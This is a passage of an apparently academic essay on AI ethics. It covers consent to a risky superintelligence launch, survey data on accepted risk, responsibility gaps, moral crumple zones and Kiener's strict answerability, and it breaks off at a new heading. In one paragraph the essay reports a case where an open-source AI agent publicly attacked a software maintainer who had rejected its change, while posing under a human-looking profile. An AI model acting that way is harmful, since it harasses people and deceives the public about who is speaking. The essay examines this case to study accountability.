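Patients normally agree to surgery, but a launch would expose eight billion people to its risks whether or not they agreed, and their interests differ. If success would give everyone twenty more years, the break-even risk is 1 − 9/29, or 69%, for an 80-year-old with nine years left, and 1 − 70/90, or 22%, for a ten-year-old with seventy years left. A launch with a 40% risk would raise the 80-year-old's expected remaining years from 9 to about 17, but lower the ten-year-old's from 70 to 54.

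Bostrom recognises this conflict. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that policy should perhaps favour them because they are worse off. This is a serious argument, and young, comfortable people should be careful about dismissing it. But having more to gain doesn't entitle some people to impose the risk on everyone else, just as a dying patient who wants an experimental operation isn't entitled to have it performed on the rest of the ward.

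A defender of launching can reply that the dying haven't agreed to a delay either. Millions of them would die while everyone waited for the last objector to agree, so unanimous consent can't be the standard here, just as it couldn't be for driverless cars. But waiting leaves people with the illnesses and prospects they already have, while a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived for decades. That difference puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to launch, though it doesn't make every launch wrong.

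A public decision would be an imperfect substitute, because people who lose an ordinary vote can campaign to reverse the result, which they couldn't do after an extinction. A decision by the parliament of the developer's country would be much better than a decision by one company, but the risk would fall on people in every country, and most of them would have no vote there.

A launch like this also needs more justification in advance than an ordinary risky decision because the whole justification has to come beforehand. When the hospital's patient died, her daughter could ask for an explanation, and the hospital could compensate her and change its practice. After an extinction, nobody would be left to ask for an explanation or give one.

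### What people say they would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and twenty more years of life. For someone with forty years left, the offer is a 99% chance of gaining twenty years and a 1% chance of losing forty. Counting only expected years of life, the gain is about fifty times the loss, and the two would be equal at a risk of 33%.

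They could be making a mistake, since people often struggle to think about small probabilities. But they may also care about their children, future generations or the survival of humanity, which the simple rule leaves out. Or they may not believe the offer. Only 23% of the respondents trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

The same survey found that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. On Bostrom's simplest model, that delay would lower life expectancy from 1,330 years with an immediate launch (0.95 × 1,400) to about 1,090, because so many people would die before the launch. Most respondents even supported delays of fifty years, by which time many of them would be dead. That answer is hard to explain unless they doubt the benefits or care a good deal about people who will outlive them.

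Americans seem to want proof of safety more than a permanent ban. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. When the choice was between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% the ban. When the only alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. The 82% probably overstates how firmly people hold that view, because they were asked only to agree or disagree with a statement that mentioned neither benefits nor the downsides of waiting. In a survey that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published in July, 49.5% of Americans rejected the idea that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. That question was about AI in general, but the result suggests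 that few people share Jonas's position in its absolute form.

The survey answers fit Bostrom's argument least when they are broken down by age. If people thought mainly about their own life expectancy, older voters should be the keenest on a fast launch. Yet the AI Policy Institute found that 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Bostrom points out that what people say needn't match their narrow self-interest, since grandparents care about their grandchildren and different groups may have different beliefs about the danger. That is true, but it also means that a developer can't claim to act for the old and the sick without asking them.

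These answers are better evidence of what people would refuse than of how much they worry. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A person can reasonably refuse a risk without campaigning against it, especially if they don't think campaigning would help. Still, opinions held this loosely could change once the benefits became visible, or after a serious accident.

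These surveys all come from Australia and the United States. Jones's model implies that people in poor countries should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption would benefit them more. They would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, but the surveys left them out and so can't show what humanity as a whole would accept.

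## Can harm from AI be nobody's fault?

Even a justified risk sometimes ends in harm. At the triage hospital, a woman died of a torn aorta although everyone had taken due care, and her death seemed to be nobody's fault. Some philosophers expect AI to make such cases common, and fear that this will undermine the practice of holding people responsible. Others reply that somebody is nearly always at fault, or that little would be lost if nobody were.

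### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. With an ordinary machine, we can use this condition to tell who is responsible. If you use a candle normally and burn down your house, you are responsible, because you knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because you had no reason to expect that.

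Learning machines reduce everyone's control. Programmers used to write out a machine's behaviour line by line, so they could find and correct any mistake. A neural network learns from examples instead, and stores the results as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Its makers can only test it and see what it does. If it goes on learning after the sale, its behaviour also depends on places and people they have never seen. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents may have had no idea that it would. The argument runs:

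1. A person is at fault for a harm only if they could control and foresee it.
2. The makers and users of some learning machines can't control or foresee some of the harm these machines do.
3. The machines can't be at fault themselves.
4. So some harm is nobody's fault.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face harms that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover.

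The argument depends on what counts as foreseeing a harm. The hospital board foresaw that its software would kill about one patient a year, but not which patient or why. Matthias doesn't think statistical knowledge of this kind is enough. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he says, that is no guarantee against errors. But people can be at fault for installing a lift if they knew enough to decide against it, even if they didn't know exactly how it would fail.

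### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow uses a similar argument to reach a practical conclusion. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The AI hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken its target. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

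Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army about this danger, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less they could predict its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who sent the weapon into battle is a better candidate, since we hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the officer for its choice. The third candidate is the machine itself. Punishing it would require making it suffer in a way that could move us to pity, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer like that. If one did, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

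Sparrow then argues that a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. Killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. In practice, courts also can't enforce the laws of war if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but a weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible fails this requirement, so using it would be wrong. He thinks requiring a human to approve every attack would help only for a while, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link.

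Sparrow's argument is weakest where it clears the officer. He concedes that if the machine were merely unpredictable, the officer would be responsible, as with artillery. The machine must therefore choose in some stronger sense, which he admits is "somewhat mysterious". He compares it to a child soldier, who can make decisions but is too young to be fully responsible for them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies that AI must create a responsibility gap, uses this comparison against him. When a child soldier kills civilians, most people blame the officer who handed the child a gun. The officer's lack of control over the child is no excuse, because it is the reason that sending the child was wrong.

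A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that a responsibility gap is most plausible when people deploy a weapon without knowing that it could commit a war crime. An officer who has read Sparrow would find it hard to claim ignorance of that risk. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also rejects the idea that nobody would be responsible, and uses the military chain of command to determine who is.

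The moral requirement is doubtful too. Suppose human soldiers would unlawfully kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 20. Sparrow's rule would forbid the weapons, so 80 more civilians would die, and they would surely rather survive than have someone to prosecute. Sparrow could answer that if nobody faces punishment, armies have less reason to keep the deaths from rising from 20 to 200. That is a strong reason to hold a particular officer responsible for each deployment, but it doesn't require a ban if an officer can be held responsible.

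Sparrow has since also argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that accepted weapons are no different. But consistency could mean either accepting autonomous weapons or rejecting some accepted ones, and Sparrow already condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody decides whom they kill.

### Blaming the decision to deploy

The reply about the child soldier also applies outside war. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment but knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive. On the chapter's account, responsibility requires helping to cause the harm, making a considered decision and knowing the relevant risks, but not controlling what happens afterwards.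 A person who deploys an unpredictable AI system can meet all three conditions.

This is a good reply to anyone who says "the machine did it", but it doesn't show that someone is at *fault*. Suppose a healthy driver blacks out for the first time. She too chose to drive, knowing that healthy people occasionally black out, but nobody would blame her. The driver with epilepsy is different only if the chance of a seizure was too high to justify the trip. Similarly, the hospital board is at fault for the woman's death only if it shouldn't have installed the software, or should have installed it differently. (Maximilian Kiener argues that because people can owe an explanation without being at fault, responsibility for harm from AI is abundant rather than missing.)

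The chapter also calls the user, including the occupant of a self-driving car, the most obvious culprit. That may be fair to an owner who ignored the manual, but hardly to a passenger in a driverless taxi, who knows much less about the risks than the company does.

The chapter allows that a gap could remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The galloping dog is probably not such a case. Its makers may not have predicted the gallop, but anyone can foresee that a robot running around a flat might collide with a child.

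### Older machines and blameless accidents

Blameless accidents are much older than AI, and one of Matthias's own examples involves a machine that does not learn. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control while a sandstorm blocks the view and each radio signal takes twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost.

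In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon see the debate as continuing an old disagreement about how much attitudes such as resentment matter to responsibility. People look for a culprit when a machine does something that would have been wrong if a person had done it, though they usually don't when a branch falls on someone. The software missed the torn aorta, but a careful nurse could have missed it too and would not have been at fault. If the software had given a low rank to someone who was plainly bleeding to death, it would have made an error for which we would blame a nurse.

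Even then, having nobody to blame may matter little compared with the lives saved. Suppose careless staff would have caused two of the four deaths that the hospital's faster sorting prevents each year. The families of those two patients would have had someone to blame, but with the software all four patients live and one other dies through nobody's fault. It would be perverse to prefer the old arrangement because more of its deaths were somebody's fault.

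The loss of an explanation is more serious. Engineers can usually take apart a failed pump and find the broken piece, but they may never find out why a neural network gave a dying patient a low rank, and another hospital may be running the same software.

### Many hands and hidden hands

Blame can be hard to place when a machine is unpredictable, but also when many people each contribute a little to a harm, which is known as the "problem of many hands". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates this problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made it unstable once water came in. Several people were at fault, but it was hard to work out how much each was to blame.

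When many people contribute to a harm, their combined fault can be less than the harm would suggest. Suppose the triage software's developer assumes that nurses will record every important symptom, while the hospital assumes that the software will prompt nurses for any symptom that matters. A patient dies because nobody entered an important symptom. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but nobody was responsible for comparing them. If anyone is at fault, it is whoever should have assigned that responsibility.

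Organisations can also arrange their work so that nobody gets blamed. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports that critics accuse Facebook of this, which they call "agency laundering". After it emerged that Facebook's algorithm had helped advertisers to place antisemitic ads, the company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the algorithm's complexity. Facebook had chosen to let software handle the ads, which saved the cost of paying people to approve them. The company is still to blame, since it controlled the arrangement and profited from it.

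Both problems can arise without AI, though AI can make them worse. The ferry had no learning software, and officials were blaming "the system" long before computers. Clear duties and good records help when many people are involved, but they do little to make a neural network predictable. Matthias has come to emphasise power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

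### What people who work on AI say about accountability

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further than most and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. In what they call "constitutive" unaccountability, nobody can justify what happened, submit to judgement and face the consequences, so only changing the arrangement can help.

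The team began with 15 research papers, then re-analysed 27 interviews they had conducted for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees did technical work on AI, seven were legal specialists and seven studied or managed its social side. On average, the interviewees had six years' experience. The researchers marked each passage that described an obstacle to accountability and sorted the obstacles into twenty themes under nine headings.

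| Condition | What it means | Passages in papers | Passages in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Many people, firms or AI agents share the work, or a firm is too powerful to hold to account | 69 | 55 |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can punish the party at the centre, such as a piece of software | 19 | 21 |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or people don't know them | 18 | 58 |
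| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace its cause | 68 | 26 |
| Moral incapacity | The system can't understand or feel consequences | 29 | 12 |
| Temporal rationalization | The system acts too fast for people to oversee, or changes until their checks are out of date | 21 | 19 |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame to others or to the software | 41 | 33 |
| Ideological rationalization | Companies present AI as inevitable or ungovernable | 27 | 4 |
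| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come before accountability | 23 | 20 |

The counts show how much material the researchers found under each heading, not how common each problem is. Still, the scholars and practitioners seem to worry about different things. Unclear or unknown rules account for nearly a quarter of the interview passages but only 6% of those from the papers. Twenty interview passages concern people who weren't aware of the standards for their own work or had no contact with them. None of the papers raised this problem, though training could fix much of it.

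The researchers turned their themes into twenty questions and applied them to a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI agent carry out long tasks by itself. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-looking profile on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side. The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

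That score overstates the problem. Three of the questions ask whether the AI is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand consequences, and every current AI system would fail all three. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system. More importantly, somebody had set the agent running and given it the means to publish, and the program's default settings encouraged it to take on a human personality. There were people to blame, even if nobody knew the operator's name. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this to stepping in chewing gum that somebody must have dropped, even though you can't find out who.

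Nguyen and colleagues say that people could overcome most of the conditions by using existing measures or by changing rules and incentives. The only condition nobody can remove is software's inability to feel punishment or remorse, which matters only to someone who wants to punish software. One interviewee compared the situation to a dog bite, where the victim sues the dog's owner.

### The moral crumple zone

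When responsibility is unclear, people may also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the people behind it.

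One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

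Elish sees the same danger in self-driving cars. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, soon faced a possible manslaughter charge.

A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and Elish doesn't claim that the operators at Three Mile Island made no mistakes. A safety driver also has some control, since their job is to watch the road. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the person could see, how long they had to react and whether they had the authority to intervene. So a rule that a human must approve every decision can provide someone to blame without giving that person much control. Sparrow's concern about punishing officers unfairly is reasonable for the same reason, but it is about how people fill the responsibility gap and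 doesn't show that the gap exists.

### Relief from tragic choices

Danaher thinks people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and a person who meets one still wrongs somebody by failing the other. Suppose a doctor can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. The doctor can pretend the choice isn't tragic, choose and live with the guilt, or leave the choice to someone else. Leaving it to another person only passes the distress on to them. A machine feels none, so letting it choose could spare everyone the distress, provided nobody then looks for a human to blame.

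Danaher limits this to reliable systems and truly tragic choices, and he wants open discussion before anyone delegates those choices to a machine. He argues that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the delegated choice is agonising, in reply to the objection that using the machine is still a choice. Similarly, two people who can't settle a dispute may be wise to send it to an arbitrator, and they aren't to blame for the ruling.

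This argument is persuasive about guilt, since nobody gains if a doctor feels guilty for years after doing as well as anyone could. But it covers fewer cases than it might seem to, because most AI accidents are mistakes. In the case of the woman with the torn aorta, the software was wrong about her, and nobody faced a tragic choice between her and another patient.

Even in tragic cases, the people who lose are owed more than Danaher's proposal gives them. Somebody has to decide how much weight the machine should give to age, or at least choose the data it learns this from. Danaher suggests that it can be better to leave these trade-offs hidden. That might comfort the doctor, but the 80-year-old's family could never find out whether the hospital had valued her life less. A published rule would also relieve the doctor of much of the burden, and the family could challenge it.

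### Doing without blame

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that there are responsibility gaps involving AI, but denies that AI itself creates them and doubts that we lose much because of them. Blame is supposed to make people behave better and repair the harm they do, but Gogoshin argues that it often does neither. Research on addiction suggests that blame hinders recovery, and people who fear blame hide their mistakes.

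One of her examples, taken from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota, which used to fire workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers therefore hid small problems until they became large ones. When Toyota began to treat each reported mistake as useful information about the whole process, the quality of its cars improved greatly. Air traffic controllers made far fewer errors after a similar change. Gogoshin wants to replace blame for AI harms with control beforehand. People affected by a system should know what it does and how often it fails, and should agree to its use.

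These examples show that blaming workers can be bad for safety, but they don't show that a company would be as careful if nobody could blame its directors. Toyota had reason to look for faults because it wanted to build better cars and its customers noticed bad ones. A developer whose product endangers people who aren't its customers has less reason to look, and may gain by hiding the faults it finds. A sensible rule would be to protect people who report honest mistakes and still blame those who conceal mistakes or take reckless risks.

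Gogoshin's case is strongest where there really is a responsibility gap. If everyone took due care, blame could not improve anyone's conduct, so losing blame does little damage to safety. But careless companies may claim that their accidents belong in this category, so someone has to investigate before anyone can say that a death was nobody's fault.

Blame can also show that the victim mattered. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that there are other ways to do this, such as holding a funeral. But the dead woman's daughter can hold a funeral without hearing from the hospital, and she may reasonably want the people who chose the software to acknowledge what happened to her mother.

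## What do people owe for harm they caused without fault?

In *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Suppose the driver was sober, his brakes were good, and the child ran out from between two parked cars. He is still unlikely to feel about the death as a bystander would. He will think that *he* killed a child, and he may want to do something for the family even though he knows that nothing could make up for the death.

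Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Only the driver can feel it, because it is regret at having killed the child, whereas a bystander can regret only that the child died. The driver's friends will tell him, correctly, that it wasn't his fault. But Williams noticed that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily, even though his reaction doesn't change how well he drove.

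Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, asks whether agent-regret makes sense, since it resembles self-reproach in someone with nothing to reproach himself for. A driver who feels it after killing a child through no fault of his own needn't be making a mistake. He did kill the child, and that fact could affect what he should do next even if it doesn't show that he drove badly. Even if the feeling were a mistake, it might be a useful one, because people who dread it drive more carefully.

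The case belongs to a wider problem that Williams and Thomas Nagel named moral luck. Luck affects people's happiness and success, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains, we might expect it not to affect their moral standing. Suppose two hospitals install the same triage software after the same careful tests. Fatal errors average one a year at each, so each has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of having none in the first year. That year, an error kills a patient at only one of them. The two boards made the same decision on the same evidence, so it would be odd to think worse of one than of the other, even though only one has to face a bereaved family.

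### Taking responsibility

Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), tries to accommodate both thoughts. She holds that outsiders should blame equally careless people equally, whatever harm each causes. But the person who caused the harm should feel a special connection to it, even if they weren't careless. Wolf thinks it is a virtue, though one without a name, to accept more responsibility for the effects of one's actions than others could demand. She compares it to generosity, since a generous person gives more than anyone has a right to. On this view, the driver who goes to see the family does something admirable, and a driver who never thinks of going has a defect of character.

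This seems right about the driver's feelings but too weak about the family's position. If the daughter of the woman with the torn aorta asks the hospital why her mother died, the hospital owes her a reply.

David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012) that immediately after the accident the driver isn't responsible for the death, but that he can make himself responsible by an act of will and ought to do so. Promising is a similar act, because it creates an obligation that the person didn't have before, and sometimes people ought to promise. The "penumbra" in the title is the area just outside a person's control, where the effects of their actions are still close enough to be theirs to take on.

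It is hard to see how declaring yourself responsible for something could make you responsible for it. Announcing that you are responsible for a storm, for example, changes nothing. The difficulty is greatest when the declaration is supposed to make someone blameworthy. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander should accept blame in advance for anything that autonomous weapons do under her command. But if she takes due care, she has done nothing wrong, and if she doesn't, she is to blame whether or not she agreed to it. She could more plausibly agree to be the person who explains what the weapons did.

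### Strict moral answerability

Maximilian Kiener thinks the driver doesn't need to create any responsibility, because he had some from the start. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, builds the argument around a "Lorry Driver Paradox", a set of three claims that each look plausible but can't all be true. One way to set out such a puzzle is:

- The driver owes the child's family an answer for the death.
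- People owe an answer only for what they are responsible for.
- Nobody is responsible for a harm that came about through no fault of theirs.

Wolf could soften the first claim by treating the answer as good to give but not owed. Kiener's solution, strict moral answerability, is to reject the third claim.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it (the causation clause) and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm (the obligation clause). The driver meets both clauses because he killed the child and anyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. His answerability is strict because he need not have broken that duty to be answerable.

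Under the obligation clause, not everyone who played some part in causing a harm is answerable for it. Suppose a stranger had stopped the driver to ask for directions. Without that delay, the lorry would have passed before the child ran out, so the stranger helped to cause the death too. But asking for directions doesn't carry a duty to guard against road accidents, so the clause doesn't make the stranger answerable for the death.

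An eyewitness could describe the accident better than the driver, but only the driver can give his reasons, such as why he was going at that speed and what he did to avoid hitting anyone. His answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the family may demand this answer even if a police report has cleared him, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

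The argument for this starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that when people don't do what they had reason to do, the reason doesn't "evaporate", even if they were justified. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today, but couldn't, now has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.

The lorry driver doesn't quite fit, because his duty was to take care, and he took it. Kiener replies that the precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe and failed to do so. The next best thing can't be to dismiss the death as none of his business, because that would disrespect the family and add a second harm, which philosophers call an expressive harm. By answering, the driver accepts that the accident has connected him to people who used to be strangers. It also gives the family, who have suffered far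 more than he has, a claim on him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but says it is not a knockdown argument.

A possible rival explanation is that a person's role matters more than whether they caused the harm. Suppose a lifeguard does everything right and a swimmer still drowns. She didn't cause the death, but most people would expect her to speak to the family, and would think her callous if she refused. This matters for AI because many of the harms are failures to help. The triage software, for example, didn't cause the tear in the woman's aorta. Kiener sets aside the problems that omissions raise for the causation clause. But if the lifeguard owes an answer, the hospital probably does too, whether or not we say it "caused" the death.

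Kiener borrows the word "strict" from law, where evidence that someone took due care makes no difference to strict liability. With strict moral answerability, the driver can't refuse to answer for the harm, but evidence that he took due care is the best thing his answer can contain, because it shows that nobody is to blame.

### Shoemaker's objection

David Shoemaker (*Responsibility from the Margins*, 2015) denies that a driver who hits a pedestrian despite driving well is answerable at all. On his account, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The test is whether, looking back, they would stand by their reasons or have grounds to decide differently next time. The driver had no reason for hitting the pedestrian that he could stand by, and because he drove well, he has no grounds to decide differently.

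Shoemaker also argues that people must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The driver had none, because the child appeared too suddenly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that he had an earlier opportunity. Whenever he checked his brakes or slowed down near a school, he was responding to the reasons against killing a child, even though nothing he did could have saved this one.

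That answers the point about opportunity, but it is a weaker answer to the point about judgement. If the driver's precautions were faultless, the family's questions can't reveal a bad judgement for him to revise. The family seems to want something else from him, such as an assurance that the child's life mattered to him. Shoemaker could agree that the driver owes them this without calling it responsibility, and to that extent the disagreement is about which word to use.

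The hospital board, by contrast, stands by its reasons and would presumably make the same decision again. So even on Shoemaker's test, the board seems answerable for accepting the risk, though perhaps not for this particular death. The doctor who let the low ranking stand is more like the lorry driver, having acted on the available evidence without choosing between patients' lives.

### Carol, Dan and everyone else

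For AI, the difficulty may be that too many people are answerable. Kiener imagines several crashes involving a self-driving car. Carol led the engineers who designed its software, and Dan uses the car.

| Case | Carol's part | Dan's part | Who is answerable for the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric overdetermination | An unexpected anomaly in her software makes the car accelerate | His settings make it accelerate too, and either cause would have been enough | Both |
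| Pre-emptive overdetermination | Her backup system would have malfunctioned and made the car accelerate if his settings hadn't | A glitch in his settings makes it accelerate | Dan |
| Joint causation | Her software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up | His fuel-saving tyres grip poorly on wet roads, so the car skids | Both |

In the first case, Kiener considers Carol and Dan each fully responsible, not half responsible. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who holds that sharing responsibility doesn't reduce anyone's portion of it. If two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible, though not solely responsible, and neither can excuse himself by pointing to the other. Carol and Dan didn't mean to kill anyone, but if either refused to discuss the crash because the other had also caused it,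 the victim's family would have the same complaint as the family of the child.

In the second case, only Dan answers for the crash, because it happened before Carol's backup could cause it. This is correct about causation, but it would be strange if Carol had nothing to explain. Only luck separates her from Dan, since the fault in her system would have produced the same crash a moment later. She may not owe the victim's family an answer for the death, but other people may be relying on the same system, and they have a strong claim to hear about the fault.

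In the third case, neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. (Dan may not be entirely blameless, since he bought tyres with less grip and trusted the car to cope.) Another philosopher, Sara Bernstein, proposes that people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to their causal contribution. But theories of causation differ on how large each contribution is, for example when two assassins shoot the same victim. If causing means transferring energy, each assassin contributes less when both bullets are needed to kill than when either would be enough. If causing means making a difference, each contributes more when both are needed, because the victim would have lived without his shot.

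Kiener doesn't need to settle this, because a person either owes an answer or doesn't, and even a small contribution is enough to owe one. A larger contribution can strengthen the duty and make it reasonable for the victims to approach that person first. The people who owe an answer then also include the testers who missed the anomaly, the designers of the warning screen, the consultants who estimated the risk and the officials who approved the car. They all had some duty to guard against crashes and they all contributed, so Kiener finds an abundance of responsible people where Matthias found a gap.

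### An answer owed by everyone

Having many people responsible may not help the victims much. If 300 people worked on the triage software, the daughter could in theory question all of them, and each could truthfully say they had done their own part carefully. She would still not know why the hospital trusted the software with patients like her mother.

Kiener presents the problem as a dilemma. Holding everyone answerable is impractical, and picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for somebody to take responsibility by volunteering to answer. Volunteers give others permission to question them, so questioning them isn't unfair. Enoch's proposal had the difficulty that people would be creating responsibility out of nothing, but these volunteers were already answerable.

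This works only if the right person volunteers. A junior doctor under pressure from managers might step forward and become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and a press officer might know too little to answer anything. The choice needn't be arbitrary, because the daughter has good reason to start with whoever made the decision, can see the records and has the authority to change the system. Baum and colleagues consider the order in which people should answer a manageable governance problem, because there are at least people who are responsible. A hospital could solve much of this problem by naming, before it switches the software on, the person who will meet families if something goes wrong.

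That person may be unable to explain why a neural network ranked the patient low. Baum and colleagues argue that the right to an answer doesn't depend on such an explanation. In their example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, dozens of messages an hour, and it declines so many meetings that one student loses his supervision. Even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed each request, she can tell him why she delegated the job, what instructions she gave and how often she checked the results. If the instructions should have treated students differently from routine callers, she can admit that.

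Kiener goes further and asks why anyone would still need blame once people reliably answered for the harm they caused, except when their answers reveal a fault. That is a large exception, and the people answering often control the logs and test results that would reveal the fault, so someone needs the power to check what they say.

### Floridi's and Young's collective accounts

Luciano Floridi would spread responsibility even more widely. *Faultless responsibility* (2016) deals with harms that result from many interactions, each neither good nor bad in itself, among people, programs and teams that work through software. Floridi proposes that every agent who helped cause such a harm should by default be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, although the default can be overridden if there are grounds to do so. He takes the idea partly from the training of neural networks, in which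 an algorithm works backwards from an error in the output and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. If all the agents know they will be held responsible for such harms, they have a reason to look out for trouble beyond their own tasks.

Unlike Kiener's condition, Floridi's rule has no obligation clause. The clerks who typed up the old hospital records from which the triage software learned helped shape the woman's ranking, so under Floridi's rule they would be responsible for her death unless something overrode the default. Under Kiener's condition, most of them would never have been answerable for it, because guarding against triage errors wasn't part of their job. Floridi's rule might still lead hospitals to keep better records. But it makes more sense as a way of improving a network than as an account of what anyone owes a particular victim, especially since some of the agents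 in the network are programs, which can't owe her anything.

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) focuses on changing unjust processes rather than finding someone to blame for them. Her best-known example is sweatshop clothing. Someone who buys a cheap shirt usually hasn't wronged any particular worker, but takes part in a process that keeps many workers poor and unsafe. Young thought that blaming such people mostly makes them defensive. In her view, they share a responsibility to change the process, which they can meet only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they gain from it, how much they have at stake in changing it and whether they belong to a group that could organise others.

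Young was writing about structural injustice, not accidents, but her idea applies to some problems with AI. If fifty hospitals use the same software, a rare kind of error may happen only once or twice at each, so none of them will recognise the pattern. The hospitals, the developer and the regulator could create a joint register of errors. Young's idea also applies to the race between AI companies, where each can say that slowing down alone would change little.

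Martha Nussbaum objects, in her foreword to the book, that people who keep ignoring a responsibility for the future are eventually at fault. If the fifty hospitals have talked about a register for ten years and still don't have one, blaming them seems fair. Even a perfect register wouldn't settle what the hospital owes the daughter, because it would help future patients and she asked about her mother.

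### How far a deployer resembles the lorry driver

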